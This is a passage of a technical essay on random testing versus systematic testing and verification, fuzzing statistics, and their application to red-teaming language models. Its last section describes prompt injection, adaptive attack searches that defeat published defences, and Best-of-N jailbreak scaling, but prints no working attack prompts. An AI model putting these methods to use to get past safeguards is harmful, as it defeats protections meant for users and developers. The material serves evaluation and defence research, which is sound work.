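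Here, 99% "confidence" means that if no test has failed, the program is certainly correct on 99% of its inputs. The 95% in the rule of three is a different kind of confidence.

The systematic method in the model is better than any that exists, because it is given the error-based partitions, which no real tool has. Once it has tested all *k* classes without finding a failure, which takes *ck* units, it has proved the program correct. With random testing, one can never be certain that every class has been tested.

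Systematic testing progresses at a constant rate and needs *xkc* units of time to reach confidence *x*. Random testing starts fast but slows down as it retests classes it has already covered. With 100 equally large classes (*k* = 100) and systematic tests that take twice as long as random ones (*c* = 2), random testing has covered 55% of the inputs after 80 units and systematic testing 40%. Both reach 80% after 160 units, and systematic testing is ahead after that.

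Böhme and Paul also derived a limit on *c* for classes of any size. There is a shorter route to the same formula. After *n* random tests, a class that contains a share *p* of the inputs is still untested with a probability of at most e^(−np). On average, it therefore adds at most *p*·e^(−np) to the untested share. This quantity is largest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it equals 1/(e*n*), because random tests have probably already hit any much larger class and a much smaller one contains few inputs. All *k* classes together leave at most *k*/(e*n*) untested, so random testing reaches confidence *x* after at most *k*/(e(1 − *x*)) tests. Systematic testing takes *xkc* units, so random testing gets there first whenever

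c > 1 / (e·x(1 − x)).

The number of classes has cancelled out, so the limit is the same for small and large programs. It is one-sided, however. A systematic method slower than the limit loses on average, but a faster one doesn't necessarily win. If all classes are equally large, the exact break-even point is −ln(1 − *x*)/*x*, which is lower:

| Confidence *x* | Break-even *c* with equal classes | Limit on *c* for any program |
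|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 37 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 368 |

If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test that takes more than 41 milliseconds is too slow to reach 90% confidence before random testing does. For 99.9% confidence, the limit is 3.7 seconds.

Slow systematic analysis becomes more worthwhile as the required confidence rises, because random testing spends more and more of its time on input classes it has already tested. If someone demands certainty, systematic analysis beats random testing however slow it is, though it may still be too slow to use.

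How quickly the break-even point rises depends on class sizes. To reach the limit of 37 at 99%, about 97% of the inputs would have to belong to a handful of huge classes, with the rest spread evenly over very many tiny ones. Böhme and Paul simulated programs with 1,000 classes and four different distributions of class size, and the break-even point at 99% never exceeded 7. A systematic method 20 times slower than random testing would therefore have lost in all four cases, despite being well within the formula's limit. Real tools should do worse than the model's ideal tool, because they test some classes twice, miss others and slow down once they have covered the easy parts of the program.

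If the aim is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time, systematic testing can be much slower per test than random testing and still match it when the errors are in tiny classes of inputs. In the most skewed of the four distributions, most classes each contained less than a millionth of the inputs, and Böhme and Paul deliberately placed most errors in small classes. Random testing found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. A systematic method could take 100 times as long per test and find just as many in the same total time.

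### Starting with random tests and switching

Since random testing is faster at first and systematic testing is faster later, Böhme and Paul combined them. Their hybrid method runs random tests and records when each one reaches a new class. It fits a curve to these times to predict the wait for the next new class, and switches to systematic testing when the predicted wait exceeds *c*. (The Good–Turing estimate provides another way to predict that wait.)

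Suppose there are 1,000 equally large classes, and a random test takes 1 unit while a systematic test takes 5. Random testing finds a new class almost every time at first, but once it has found 800, only one test in five reaches a new one. The hybrid switches to systematic testing at that point, after about 1,600 units. The remaining 200 classes take another 1,000 units, so the hybrid needs about 2,600 in total. Systematic testing alone would need 5,000 units and random testing alone about 7,500.

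Böhme and Paul prove that the hybrid is never slower on average than either of its parts. The proof assumes that *c* is known and constant, that switching takes no time, and that the systematic method can tell which classes the random tests have already covered. In the simulations, the hybrid switched after going 25 units without a discovery. It did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better, except on the most skewed distribution, where it fell slightly behind for a while.

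### Why each further bug needs more machines

A tester can also keep testing at random and buy more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much this helps by spending more than four years of processor time fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. The number of additional bugs found in a fixed time grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of machines. If doubling the machines finds one more bug, finding a second takes four times the original number, and a third takes eight times. Code coverage followed the same pattern or grew more slowly. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

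Extra machines help much more with finding the same bugs again than with finding new ones. With 512 machines, the time needed to find a set of known bugs fell from 5 hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. This speedup was built into the method, though, because Böhme and Falk simulated the machines by dividing times recorded from single fuzzers by the number of machines. That assumes perfect cooperation between machines. In a small experiment with real parallel runs, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries gained little more from the extra machines than fuzzers with no coverage feedback.

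The explanation is that bugs differ widely in frequency. If a random input triggers a bug with probability *p*, testers will almost certainly miss it while the number of tests *n* is far below 1/*p*, and almost certainly find it once *n* is far above. Suppose a program has one bug triggered by one in 1,000 inputs, another by one in 2,000, another by one in 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of *n* then lets testers find roughly one more bug. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 bugs with frequencies spread this way over many orders of magnitude and obtained the same logarithmic growth. The law fails if all the bugs are equally rare or only one is left, because doubling the number of machines then roughly doubles the chance of finding a bug, until that chance is high.

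Later work on fuzzing supports this. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) argues that fuzzing many programs briefly finds bugs more efficiently than fuzzing a few for a long time. *Raise or Check?* (2026) compares rules for deciding how many extra day-long fuzzing sessions a project should get. The most generous rule succeeded 2.78% of the time, compared with 2.32% for a more sparing one, but it used 680 sessions per vulnerability found instead of 180.

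Böhme and Falk also consider a company whose fuzzers have stopped finding bugs. It uses 100 times as many machines for a month, finds five more bugs and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for a month on twice as many machines as the company used would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another bug. This looks too low, because five bugs for a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling. Forgetting to multiply by five gives 15%.

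The attacker's tests also add to the company's own. If the trend continues, an attacker with as many machines as the company doubles the total number of tests and should expect to find about 0.75 bugs. One with twice as many machines triples the total and should expect 1.2, while one with 100 times as many should expect five. An attacker with a hundredth of the company's machines should expect only 0.01. A large testing budget therefore protects well against much smaller attackers who use the same method, but poorly against equals. An attacker with a much larger budget than the company's finds more bugs than an equal would, but not in proportion to the extra budget.

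### The assumptions applied to a language model

Böhme and Paul assume that a program has a finite number of inputs. This is true of a language model but doesn't help much, because a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 fragments each. A language model also has almost no branches for grouping prompts, so red teams have to sort them by topic or style of attack. Each class will then contain both prompts that cause failures and prompts that don't, so the numerical limits on *c* don't carry over. Hamlet and Taylor's finding still applies because it doesn't require perfect classes. Sorting prompts into categories helps if some categories concentrate failures that random prompts would rarely reach.

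Böhme and Paul's model also requires errors to be deterministic, and a language model's errors are not. They allow for programs whose behaviour depends on the order in which processes run by counting that order as part of the input. The random numbers used to draw a language model's answer can be counted as input in the same way. But then one harmless answer doesn't show that a prompt is safe, let alone a class of prompts. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 answers, all harmless, to show with 95% confidence that a prompt produces harmful ones less than 1% of the time.

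In the model, systematic testing has an advantage largely because it never tests a class twice. If every class needs 300 tests, repeats are no longer wasted, and much of that advantage disappears. For equally large classes, the break-even point at 99% confidence falls from 4.7 to about 1.2. Systematic testing keeps a larger advantage when some classes are so small that random prompts would almost never reach them 300 times.

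Uniform sampling makes little sense for prompts, since nearly all random strings of text fragments are gibberish. Böhme and Paul discuss the same problem for programs that read structured files, and say that both methods can sample from valid, typical inputs instead. Language model testers can do this with stored conversations. A confidence of 99% would then refer to 99% of the inputs from that source, not to attackers' prompts.

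Slow judging favours careful selection, because *c* compares the full time per test, including the oracle's. If an expert takes ten minutes to judge each answer and choosing a prompt carefully takes another five, *c* is only 1.5, which is below every figure in the table. If an automated judge takes one second, the same five minutes raise *c* to about 300. A red team that relies on human experts therefore has more reason to choose each prompt carefully than one with a fast automated judge. The hybrid's switching rule is still useful, since testers can measure how long they wait for each new kind of failure and compare this with the time a more careful search would take. However, the hybrid is no longer guaranteed to be at least as fast as either method alone.

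Böhme and Falk's law depends only on the probability that a test reveals each failure, so it doesn't require errors to be deterministic. It should hold for random prompts if the frequencies of a model's failures also vary over many orders of magnitude. Testers would have to check this, after first deciding when two harmful answers count as the same failure. In ordinary software, programmers can usually decide this by finding the faulty line of code.

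The law applies only if the search method stays the same. Böhme and Falk concluded that testers who have stopped finding bugs need better fuzzers more than they need more machines. In *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), which tested ordinary software, a system of AI agents found 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities in a set from a security competition, compared with 14 for its predecessor. The 36 included 9 of the 12 that most competing teams had missed, and the run cost about $1,800. Attackers of language models can change their methods too. If a new style of prompt raises the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, it helps an attacker as much as having a thousand times as many machines.

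## Controlled comparisons of testing and verification on ordinary programs

Theory can predict whether testing or verification should do better under stated assumptions. Researchers can also run both on the same programs and count the bugs each finds. The largest such comparisons use C programs with known bugs, so researchers can see what each tool missed. The winning method has varied between years and also depends on which programs are counted.

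### Ten tools on the same C programs

Beyer and Lemberger (2017), in *Software Verification*, ran six test generators and four model checkers on 5,693 C programs. Test generators, which include fuzzers, produce test inputs automatically. Of the programs, 1,490 had one known bug each, marked by a call to a special error function. A tool found the bug if it showed that the program could reach that call. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

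*Six Years Later*, the 2024 sequel by Beyer and Lemberger, gives a small example of such a task. The program reads two numbers between 0 and 255, adds them and halves the sum, all in 8-bit arithmetic. It calls the error function if the resulting mean is smaller than half the first number, which should be impossible. For 62 and 224, the sum is 286, which wraps around to 30, so the computed mean is 15. This is a small version of the midpoint bug. Random tests expose it immediately because about half of all pairs overflow. A model checker can treat the two numbers as unknowns and use a solver to find values that lead to the error call.

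The 2017 results were as follows:

| Bugs found by | All 1,490 buggy programs | The 1,115 that compile |
|---|---|---|
| Best test generator (KLEE) | 826 | 826 |
| Best model checker (ESBMC-incr) | 949 | 830 |
| All six test generators | 887 | 887 |
| All four model checkers | 1,092 | 930 |
| All ten tools | 1,176 | 1,014 |

Over the whole collection, even the weakest model checker found 830 bugs, four more than KLEE. But 375 of the buggy programs don't compile. Many of these are Linux device drivers with parts missing, and a test generator can't find bugs in programs it can't run. On the programs that compile, KLEE found more bugs than three of the four model checkers and came within four bugs of the best. The ability to analyze incomplete code is an advantage of model checking, but it is little evidence of which method is better at finding bugs in finished programs.

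The two groups also found different bugs. The test generators found 84 that every model checker missed, and the model checkers found 289 that every test generator missed. On programs that work with arrays, plain random testing found 25 of 81 bugs, while the best model checker found six. False alarms were rare in both groups. On the 4,203 programs with no known bug, no model checker raised more than six, and the three bugs the test generators reported were mistakes in the benchmark.

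KLEE is an atypical example of testing because it uses symbolic execution, a formal technique. It runs a program on unknowns instead of numbers and uses a solver to find inputs that would follow each path. AFL, the only coverage-guided fuzzer in the study, found 605 bugs, and the purely random tester found 292. Beyer and Lemberger concluded that it makes little sense to separate testing from model checking for finding bugs, and that developers should combine them.

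### Test generators overtake model checkers

Tool builders did combine testing and verification. Beyer and Lemberger's follow-up study used results from the 2023 rounds of two annual competitions, one for software verifiers and one for test generators. Both competitions included the same 1,173 buggy C programs, and tools again had 15 minutes of processor time per program. The best test generator, VeriFuzz, found 964 of the bugs, and the runner-up, FuSeBMC, found 939. The best model checker, PeSCo, found 667.

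VeriFuzz and FuSeBMC both combine fuzzing with bounded model checking, and nearly all the other test generators also used some formal technique. Combining these methods makes sense because they have different weaknesses. A fuzzer gets through easy code quickly but may never generate the one exact value needed to pass a check, which a solver can often calculate. The purely random tester in the competition found only 293 bugs. The study is therefore good evidence for hybrid tools, but it provides little support for testing without formal methods.

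Much of VeriFuzz's 297-bug lead over PeSCo also comes from one type of program. On the collection's 494 programs converted from hardware designs, VeriFuzz found 319 bugs and PeSCo 109, a difference of 210. On the other 679 programs, VeriFuzz found 645 bugs and PeSCo 558.

In the 2017 study, the ten tools together found 24% more bugs than the best one alone. In the follow-up study, all the tools together beat the best single tool in only 5 of 13 program categories, and only slightly. Beyer and Lemberger attribute this to the hybrid tools, which already combine several methods.

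The sequel also found that test generators exposed more bugs when their task was to find bugs than when it was to maximize coverage, though the size of the difference varied widely. KLEE found 541 bugs in the 679 non-hardware programs when its task was to reach the error call, but its tests exposed only 285 when its task was to execute every branch. FuSeBMC's total fell from 651 to 594.

In *Testing in Formal Verification via Witness Generation (Empirical Evaluation)* (2026), Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz compared test generators with verifiers on programs from a verification competition. They built a converter that turns a failing test into the kind of error report the competition accepts. On all 2,929 buggy programs in the relevant part of the competition, the best verifier found 1,943 bugs and the best test generator found 848. But only 1,074 of those programs suit test generators, which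 need a program that compiles, reads some input and always stops. On those, the test generator FuSeBMC found 832 bugs and CPAchecker, the winning verifier, found 706.

They then ran verifiers and test generators in pairs, giving each pair the same total processor time as a verifier running alone. The 15,310 tasks included correct programs, which only the verifier could solve, by proving them correct. The table shows how many tasks each verifier gained and lost when paired with two of the test generators: PRTest, which is purely random, and Kleef, which uses symbolic execution.

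| Verifier | With PRTest: gained / lost | With Kleef: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker | 125 / 33 | 405 / 157 |
| UAutomizer | 222 / 33 | 893 / 132 |
| CPV | 360 / 6 | 774 / 324 |
| Symbiotic | 82 / 4 | 410 / 26 |
| Bubaak | 152 / 10 | 372 / 34 |
| ESBMC-kInd | 93 / 8 | 95 / 150 |

Random testing helped all six verifiers. Kleef helped most of them more, but it also used up time that the verifiers needed, and ESBMC-kInd did worse with it than alone. Verifiers that specialize in proving programs correct, such as UAutomizer, gained the most. This agrees with Böhme and Paul's argument for running fast random tests before slow analysis, although here the two ran side by side. The pairs used more processor time overall than the verifiers alone, even on tasks that both the pair and the verifier alone could solve.

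### What small benchmark programs leave out

In these comparisons, unlike in most other studies of testing, the researchers know where the bugs are. They can count the bugs a tool missed, and they can count each bug it found only once, however many times the tool reports it.

However, the programs are unusual. Most are short and self-contained. Those that test array handling are 36 to 70 lines long, and the recursive ones are 17 to 103. Only seven of the 1,173 programs in the sequel come from real systems, five from BusyBox (a set of Unix tools) and two from Linux drivers. Together, the tools found two of those seven bugs. Seven programs are too few for a reliable rate, and length alone doesn't explain the failures, because several tools found every bug in 169 artificial programs of around 3,000 lines. Still, VeriFuzz's 82% success rate on the whole collection is weak evidence of what it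 would find in a web browser.

The benchmark also supplies the specification. Each program marks its forbidden state with a function call, so what counts as a failure is already defined and no oracle can miss one. In practice, deciding what counts as a failure is often the hardest part, as the dispute over the date of Easter showed. The programs have no parallel processes, which are where model checking is most useful. Developers see the tasks in advance and can tune their tools to them. In 2017 this probably favored the model checkers, because all four had competed on the collection before, while only one of the test generators had.

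Bug counts also don't measure how well a verifier proves programs correct, which is the main reason to use one. UAutomizer found only 311 bugs in the follow-up study, but it placed first overall in the 2025 verification competition, which also awards points for such proofs.

### Why fuzzing experiments mislead

Researchers who study fuzzing usually test real software, such as image libraries and file parsers. These programs are realistic, but nobody knows how many bugs they contain, and a fuzzer's results vary from run to run. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues examined the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found that every one lacked something important. They recommended repeating each experiment many times, comparing each new fuzzer with a sensible baseline and counting actual bugs.

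Six years later, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, checked whether researchers had followed this advice. They read 150 papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. In 55% of them, at least one experiment had fewer than ten repetitions, and 63% contained no statistical test.

Some papers did use a statistical test but repeated the experiment too few times for it to be useful. Suppose one fuzzer covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 branches in three runs, and another covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The second is obviously better, but the usual test in this field, the Mann–Whitney U test, uses only the ranking of the six results. If the fuzzers were equally good, each of the 20 ways to divide six ranks into two groups of three would be equally likely. In two of those 20, one fuzzer takes the top three places, so a perfect separation would happen by chance 10% of the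 time. With three runs each, the test can therefore never reach the conventional 5% threshold, however large the difference. With five runs each, the chance of a perfect separation falls to 0.8%, but real results are rarely perfectly separated.

Weak baselines were also common. About 23% of the papers left out either a relevant competing fuzzer or the tool that the new one extended. Another 5% gave the fuzzers unequal computing resources, in several cases by allowing the new fuzzer extra preparation time before the timed run began.

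Counting bugs is hard because one bug can crash a program in many ways. AFL calls a crash unique if the input took a new path through the code. In an experiment by Klees and colleagues, one bug could produce about 500 "unique" crashes. Grouping crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them reduced this to about 46 groups per bug. However, about 16% of the groups contained crashes from more than one bug, so this method can miss bugs as well as count the same bug more than once.

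Counting unique crashes instead of the bugs that cause them can reverse a result. Schloegel and colleagues reran part of the evaluation of MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. MemLock produced far more unique crashes than AFL on three programs. When the researchers traced the crashes to their causes, AFL had found four bugs and MemLock three. On another program, MemLock found the crashes its makers had reported only when the memory limit was set artificially low, a condition the original paper didn't mention.

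Many papers instead report how many CVEs, or entries in a public catalogue of security flaws, their fuzzer led to. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs from 35 papers. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43% and ignored 20%. The researchers classed another 11% as invalid, most of which developers had rejected or disputed. The rest were not yet public. Six CVEs credited to the fuzzer MemLock referred to a single bug, which the tested program's maintainers never acknowledged.

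Fuzzing has found many serious bugs in real software, but these problems make it hard to know whether one fuzzer is better than another. Attack success rates for AI models have a similar counting problem, since hundreds of successful prompts may exploit the same weakness.

### Agents that write tests and proofs

Maaz and colleagues built an agent that writes property-based tests. In a sample of 50 of its bug reports, 56% were valid, but only 32% were both valid and important enough to send to a package's maintainers. The researchers then had the model score every report on a 15-point scale. Of the top-scoring reports, 86% were valid and 81% were worth sending. Ranking matters because review takes time. In a later phase, expert reviewers spent an average of an hour on each bug.

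The researchers picked the 50 reports by hand, so the 56% may not hold for the other 934. They also reported five bugs to maintainers as a trial. Maintainers merged fixes for three, a fourth fix was awaiting a decision, and the fifth report was the mistaken one about Easter. One fix was for a function that should split a dictionary into chunks but returned the first chunk over and over. The agent had tested whether joining the chunks gave back the original dictionary. The study shows that agents can find real bugs this way, but not how many they miss or whether another method would have found more for the same effort.

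In a September 2026 experiment comparing testing and verification methods, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol implemented Zstd, a widely used compression format, in the programming language Rust. The 30 conditions differed only in their instructions about testing. Some prompts named a technique, such as fuzzing or property-based testing, and others named a formal tool, such as the proof assistant Lean. Four conditions supplied longer written guidance, and one gave no testing instructions. Each condition had 160 runs, half at medium effort and half at a higher setting. Each condition's score was the share of runs whose program passed every hidden test.

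No condition won by much. Agents with no testing instruction scored well above average, as did agents whose only extra instruction was "Make no mistakes", which the experimenter had included as a joke. The second group scored slightly higher than the first but behaved no differently, so that gap is probably due to chance, and other small gaps in the ranking may be too. At the higher effort setting, the fuzzing and property-based conditions did slightly better on average than the formal ones, but results at medium effort were mixed.

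The agents' working records, which are more informative than the ranking, show that agents with formal tools mostly proved things that didn't matter. Verus can prove that Rust code meets its specification, but agents used it to prove abstract facts about arithmetic and left the code itself unverified. Some proofs were circular. One assumed that three numbers lay between zero and a limit, then concluded that they did. Other agents used solvers to prove facts about a calculation but still got it wrong in the program by writing a bitwise "or" instead of a plus sign.

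One agent made the opposite of Bentley's mistake by assuming that integers had a smaller range than they did. It used Alloy, a tool for checking models of a design, to check a model with 8-bit integers, and Alloy found an overflow. The agent then made the code more complicated to prevent the overflow, which could not happen in the real program because it used 64-bit integers. Kani, a model checker that works on the Rust code itself, caught a serious bug in one of 160 runs.

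Agents told to test usually tested badly too. In the fuzzing condition, most fed the program random bytes, which it rejected at the first check. Only 10 of the 160 runs generated random inputs with the structure of real Zstd data, and five of those 10 found real bugs. Differential testing compares independent implementations of the same task. No agent wrote two complete implementations, and those that duplicated a smaller part tended to repeat the same bug in both copies. Knight and Leveson had found a milder form of this problem in their 27 programs.

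Zstd stores some of its data in reverse order, which many agents got wrong. Their tests often missed the error because the test data was a palindrome, the same in both directions. Agents in the highest-scoring condition were told to work out where subtle bugs were likely and choose inputs for which the right and wrong interpretations give different results. One of them correctly identified the reversal as a risk but still tested it with a palindrome.

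This experiment provides little evidence about how well fuzzing or formal proof works when skilled people use it. It does show that naming a method accomplishes very little if nobody chooses a relevant property or a realistic kind of input.

### Testing the specification

A proof about the wrong property is hard to notice, because the proof tool reports success. Feng's (2026) blog post *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* describes how to catch such mistakes by testing the specification instead of the program.

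One example comes from VERINA, a benchmark of programming tasks with specifications written in Lean. The task is to find the last position of a value in a sorted array, or return −1 if the value is absent. The specification had two parts:

- If the result is zero or more, the entry at that position must be the value, and no later entry may equal it.
- If the result is −1, the value must not be in the array.

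Neither part of the specification applies to a result of −2, so a verifier would certify a program that always returned −2.

The method takes a few inputs whose right answers are known and checks whether the specification allows each input, accepts its right answer and rejects every other answer. For the last check, a property-based testing tool generates wrong answers and looks for one that the specification accepts, which would show that the specification is too weak. Random answers are often too far from the right one to expose a weakness, so the tool also makes small changes to the right answer, such as adding one to a number or deleting an item from a list.

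Specifications can also be checked by proof. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with property-based testing. Testing found 13 faults in the specifications of the VERINA benchmark in nine minutes. An AI prover, which tried to show that each specification was equivalent to a newly generated one, took about eight hours, some 50 times as long, but found three faults that testing had missed. Testing also found 18 faults in a second benchmark, CLEVER. Human experts had written both sets of specifications as reference answers, and about a tenth of them were defective.

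Testing has less of an advantage with tools other than Lean. Feng notes in the blog post that verifiers such as Dafny can prove small facts about a specification in milliseconds, whereas a person or an AI model often has to construct similar proofs in Lean.

The tests can also miss specifications that are too strict. Feng and colleagues had a language model write its own specifications for the VERINA tasks, and three of the errors were restrictions that the tasks didn't call for. The tests didn't catch them because the test cases happened to satisfy those restrictions. The third check also assumes that each input has only one right answer. This holds for sorting a list of numbers, but not for most requests to a chatbot, which have many acceptable answers.

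Feng and colleagues also used tests to prepare for proofs. Their system runs a candidate program on random inputs and checks its proposed loop invariants during each run. A false invariant often fails within a few runs, which saves the prover from attempting an impossible proof. The system produced fully proved programs for 28 of 50 programming problems, with a budget of $5 per problem. The same language model, writing programs and proofs directly in Lean with the same specifications and budget, produced 17. The two approaches also differed in programming style and in how they broke up the proofs, so we can't attribute the whole difference to testing.

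## Experiments that attack AI models

Red-teaming is a search for failures, so the questions fuzzing researchers ask about each other's experiments apply to it: what generated the inputs, what judged the outputs, how large the budget was and what simpler method served as a baseline. Nobody has a list of a language model's failures, unlike the buggy C programs in the benchmark comparisons, which each had one marked bug. Researchers instead start from a list of harmful requests, such as the 520 in AdvBench, and count how many an attack gets the model to fulfil.

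In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent acts against its user.

### Attackers that adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence only against a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attackers that could adapt to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

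The automated attacks follow the same loop as a fuzzer. In the version used for the table below, one language model wrote variations on earlier attempts and another scored each result from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The score serves the same purpose as coverage in fuzzing, because it distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt. When the defence was a detector, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score, which many real attackers would not see.

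The researchers ran this search against seven of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email and a calendar. They compared it with the benchmark's own fixed attack. All figures are percentages:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed / adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini: fixed / adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 100 | 0 / 75 | 74 |
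| Spotlighting | 28 / 99 | 0 / 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 / 95 | 0 / 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 / 90 | 0 / 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 / 71 | 0 / 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 / 94 | 0 / 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 / 90 | 0 / 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 58 |

Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against four of the other five defences. Against the fifth, they made the model do a different task from the one it was given, with accuracy above 80%.

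The GPT-5 Mini results show why the baseline matters. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, so a developer who added a useless defence and ran the same test would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited the defence. With 80 scenarios, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.7% on the attack's true success rate, but that limit applies only to the fixed attack, and the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time.

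Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced the adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini to about half, but each scenario was run only once, and results vary a lot between runs. PIGuard also had the lowest success rate for the adaptive attack on Gemini, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants together broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attacked, while the search broke 69%. This compares a crowd's combined results with a single search run. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. The competition is good evidence that people find attacks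 that automated search misses, but weak evidence that a typical participant is better than the search. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and newer models may do better.

Nasr and colleagues conclude, much as Dijkstra did, that an evaluation can't prove a defence is robust. Evaluators can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. The study left out one family of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Planted instructions then can't change which actions the agent takes, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That guarantee comes from the software that people designed around the model, not from the model's learned behaviour, and it covers only tasks that an agent can plan without first reading the untrusted text.

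### How success grows with the number of attempts

Best-of-N jailbreaking is the attack closest to plain random fuzzing. The attacker sends many random variants of one request, and the request counts as broken if any variant works. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that in the original 2024 experiments, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. Once most requests are broken, each doubling of attempts therefore reduces the unbroken share by about the same factor.

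Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain where such a curve could come from. Suppose each request has its own probability *θ* of succeeding on any one attempt. It survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − *θ*)ᴺ, so the survivors are mostly requests with *θ* below about 1/*N*. If the values of *θ* follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the unbroken share eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). The exponent *α* is smaller when more of the requests are very hard to break. A tester who has measured the success rate after *n* attempts can then forecast it for a larger number *N*:

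1 − ASR(N) = (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

If 80% of requests are broken after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, the unbroken share should fall from 20% to 8% after 1,000 attempts and to 3% after 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tried this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Forecasts from 100 attempts missed the success rate at 1,000 attempts by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler calculation, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, missed by 12 points. It assumes that a request that failed 100 times can never succeed, but by the rule of three, 100 failures show only that the chance of success on each attempt is probably below 3%.

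One of the attacks on GPT-4.1 mini had succeeded on 84% of the requests after 20 attempts, 93% after 50, 99% after 200 and 99.97% after 1,000. In Böhme and Falk's fuzzing experiments, each doubling of the number of machines uncovered roughly the same number of additional bugs. In this attack, each doubling of attempts added about 7 percentage points between 20 and 50 attempts, 3 between 50 and 200, and half a point after that. Both curves arise because some failures are much rarer than others. But the attack's success rate is measured on a fixed list of requests and can't exceed 100%, so it must flatten out even if the model has many more weaknesses.

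It is less clear that the share of requests left unbroken follows a power law in the number of attempts. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, using small open models, and found that the exponent kept changing, rising from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000. A forecast that assumes a constant exponent therefore underestimates how many requests a persistent attacker will break. Biroli's model, in which the logarithm of each request's success probability roughly follows a bell curve, predicted the unbroken share to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method. At the highest numbers of attempts, the unbroken share fell exponentially because it depended on the hardest remaining request. Böhme and Falk's law has the same exception when only one bug remains.

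*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a pattern that could make forecasts err in the other direction. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100. A single beta distribution didn't fit the results, so the researchers added a group of requests with no chance of success. If such requests exist, the curve will level off below 100%, but 100 attempts can't distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

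These forecasts all assume that the attacker learns nothing from one attempt to the next. In ordinary fuzzing, *UltraFuzz* (2020) found that running n well-coordinated fuzzers in parallel gave more than an n-fold speedup, and suggested that this might undermine Böhme and Falk's law. Adaptive attackers of language models also learn as they go, and Biroli's model excludes them. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and they suspect that parallel searches would make better use of the rest.

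### When two success rates can be compared

The ranking of attacks depends on how many calls they can make to the target model, because their success rates rise at different speeds. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks, each limited to 100 calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a second language model to refine its prompts, had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96% to 91.5%.

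This is the opposite of Böhme and Paul's result, in which random testing leads at first and systematic testing overtakes it. Böhme and Paul measured time, while He and colleagues counted only calls to the target, leaving out TAP's calls to its second model. TAP can also test the same class twice, which the ideal method never does. Averaged over five models, Best-of-N succeeded on 81% of requests within 100 calls, a higher rate than six of the seven attacks that use a second model. Results varied widely between models, however. On GPT-4o, Best-of-N reached only 55% and TAP reached 85%.

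Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, say attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately. They cite a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack sampled 392 answers per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The older attack had one answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer will produce at least one success in 392 answers 98% of the time, so the figures don't show which attack is better.

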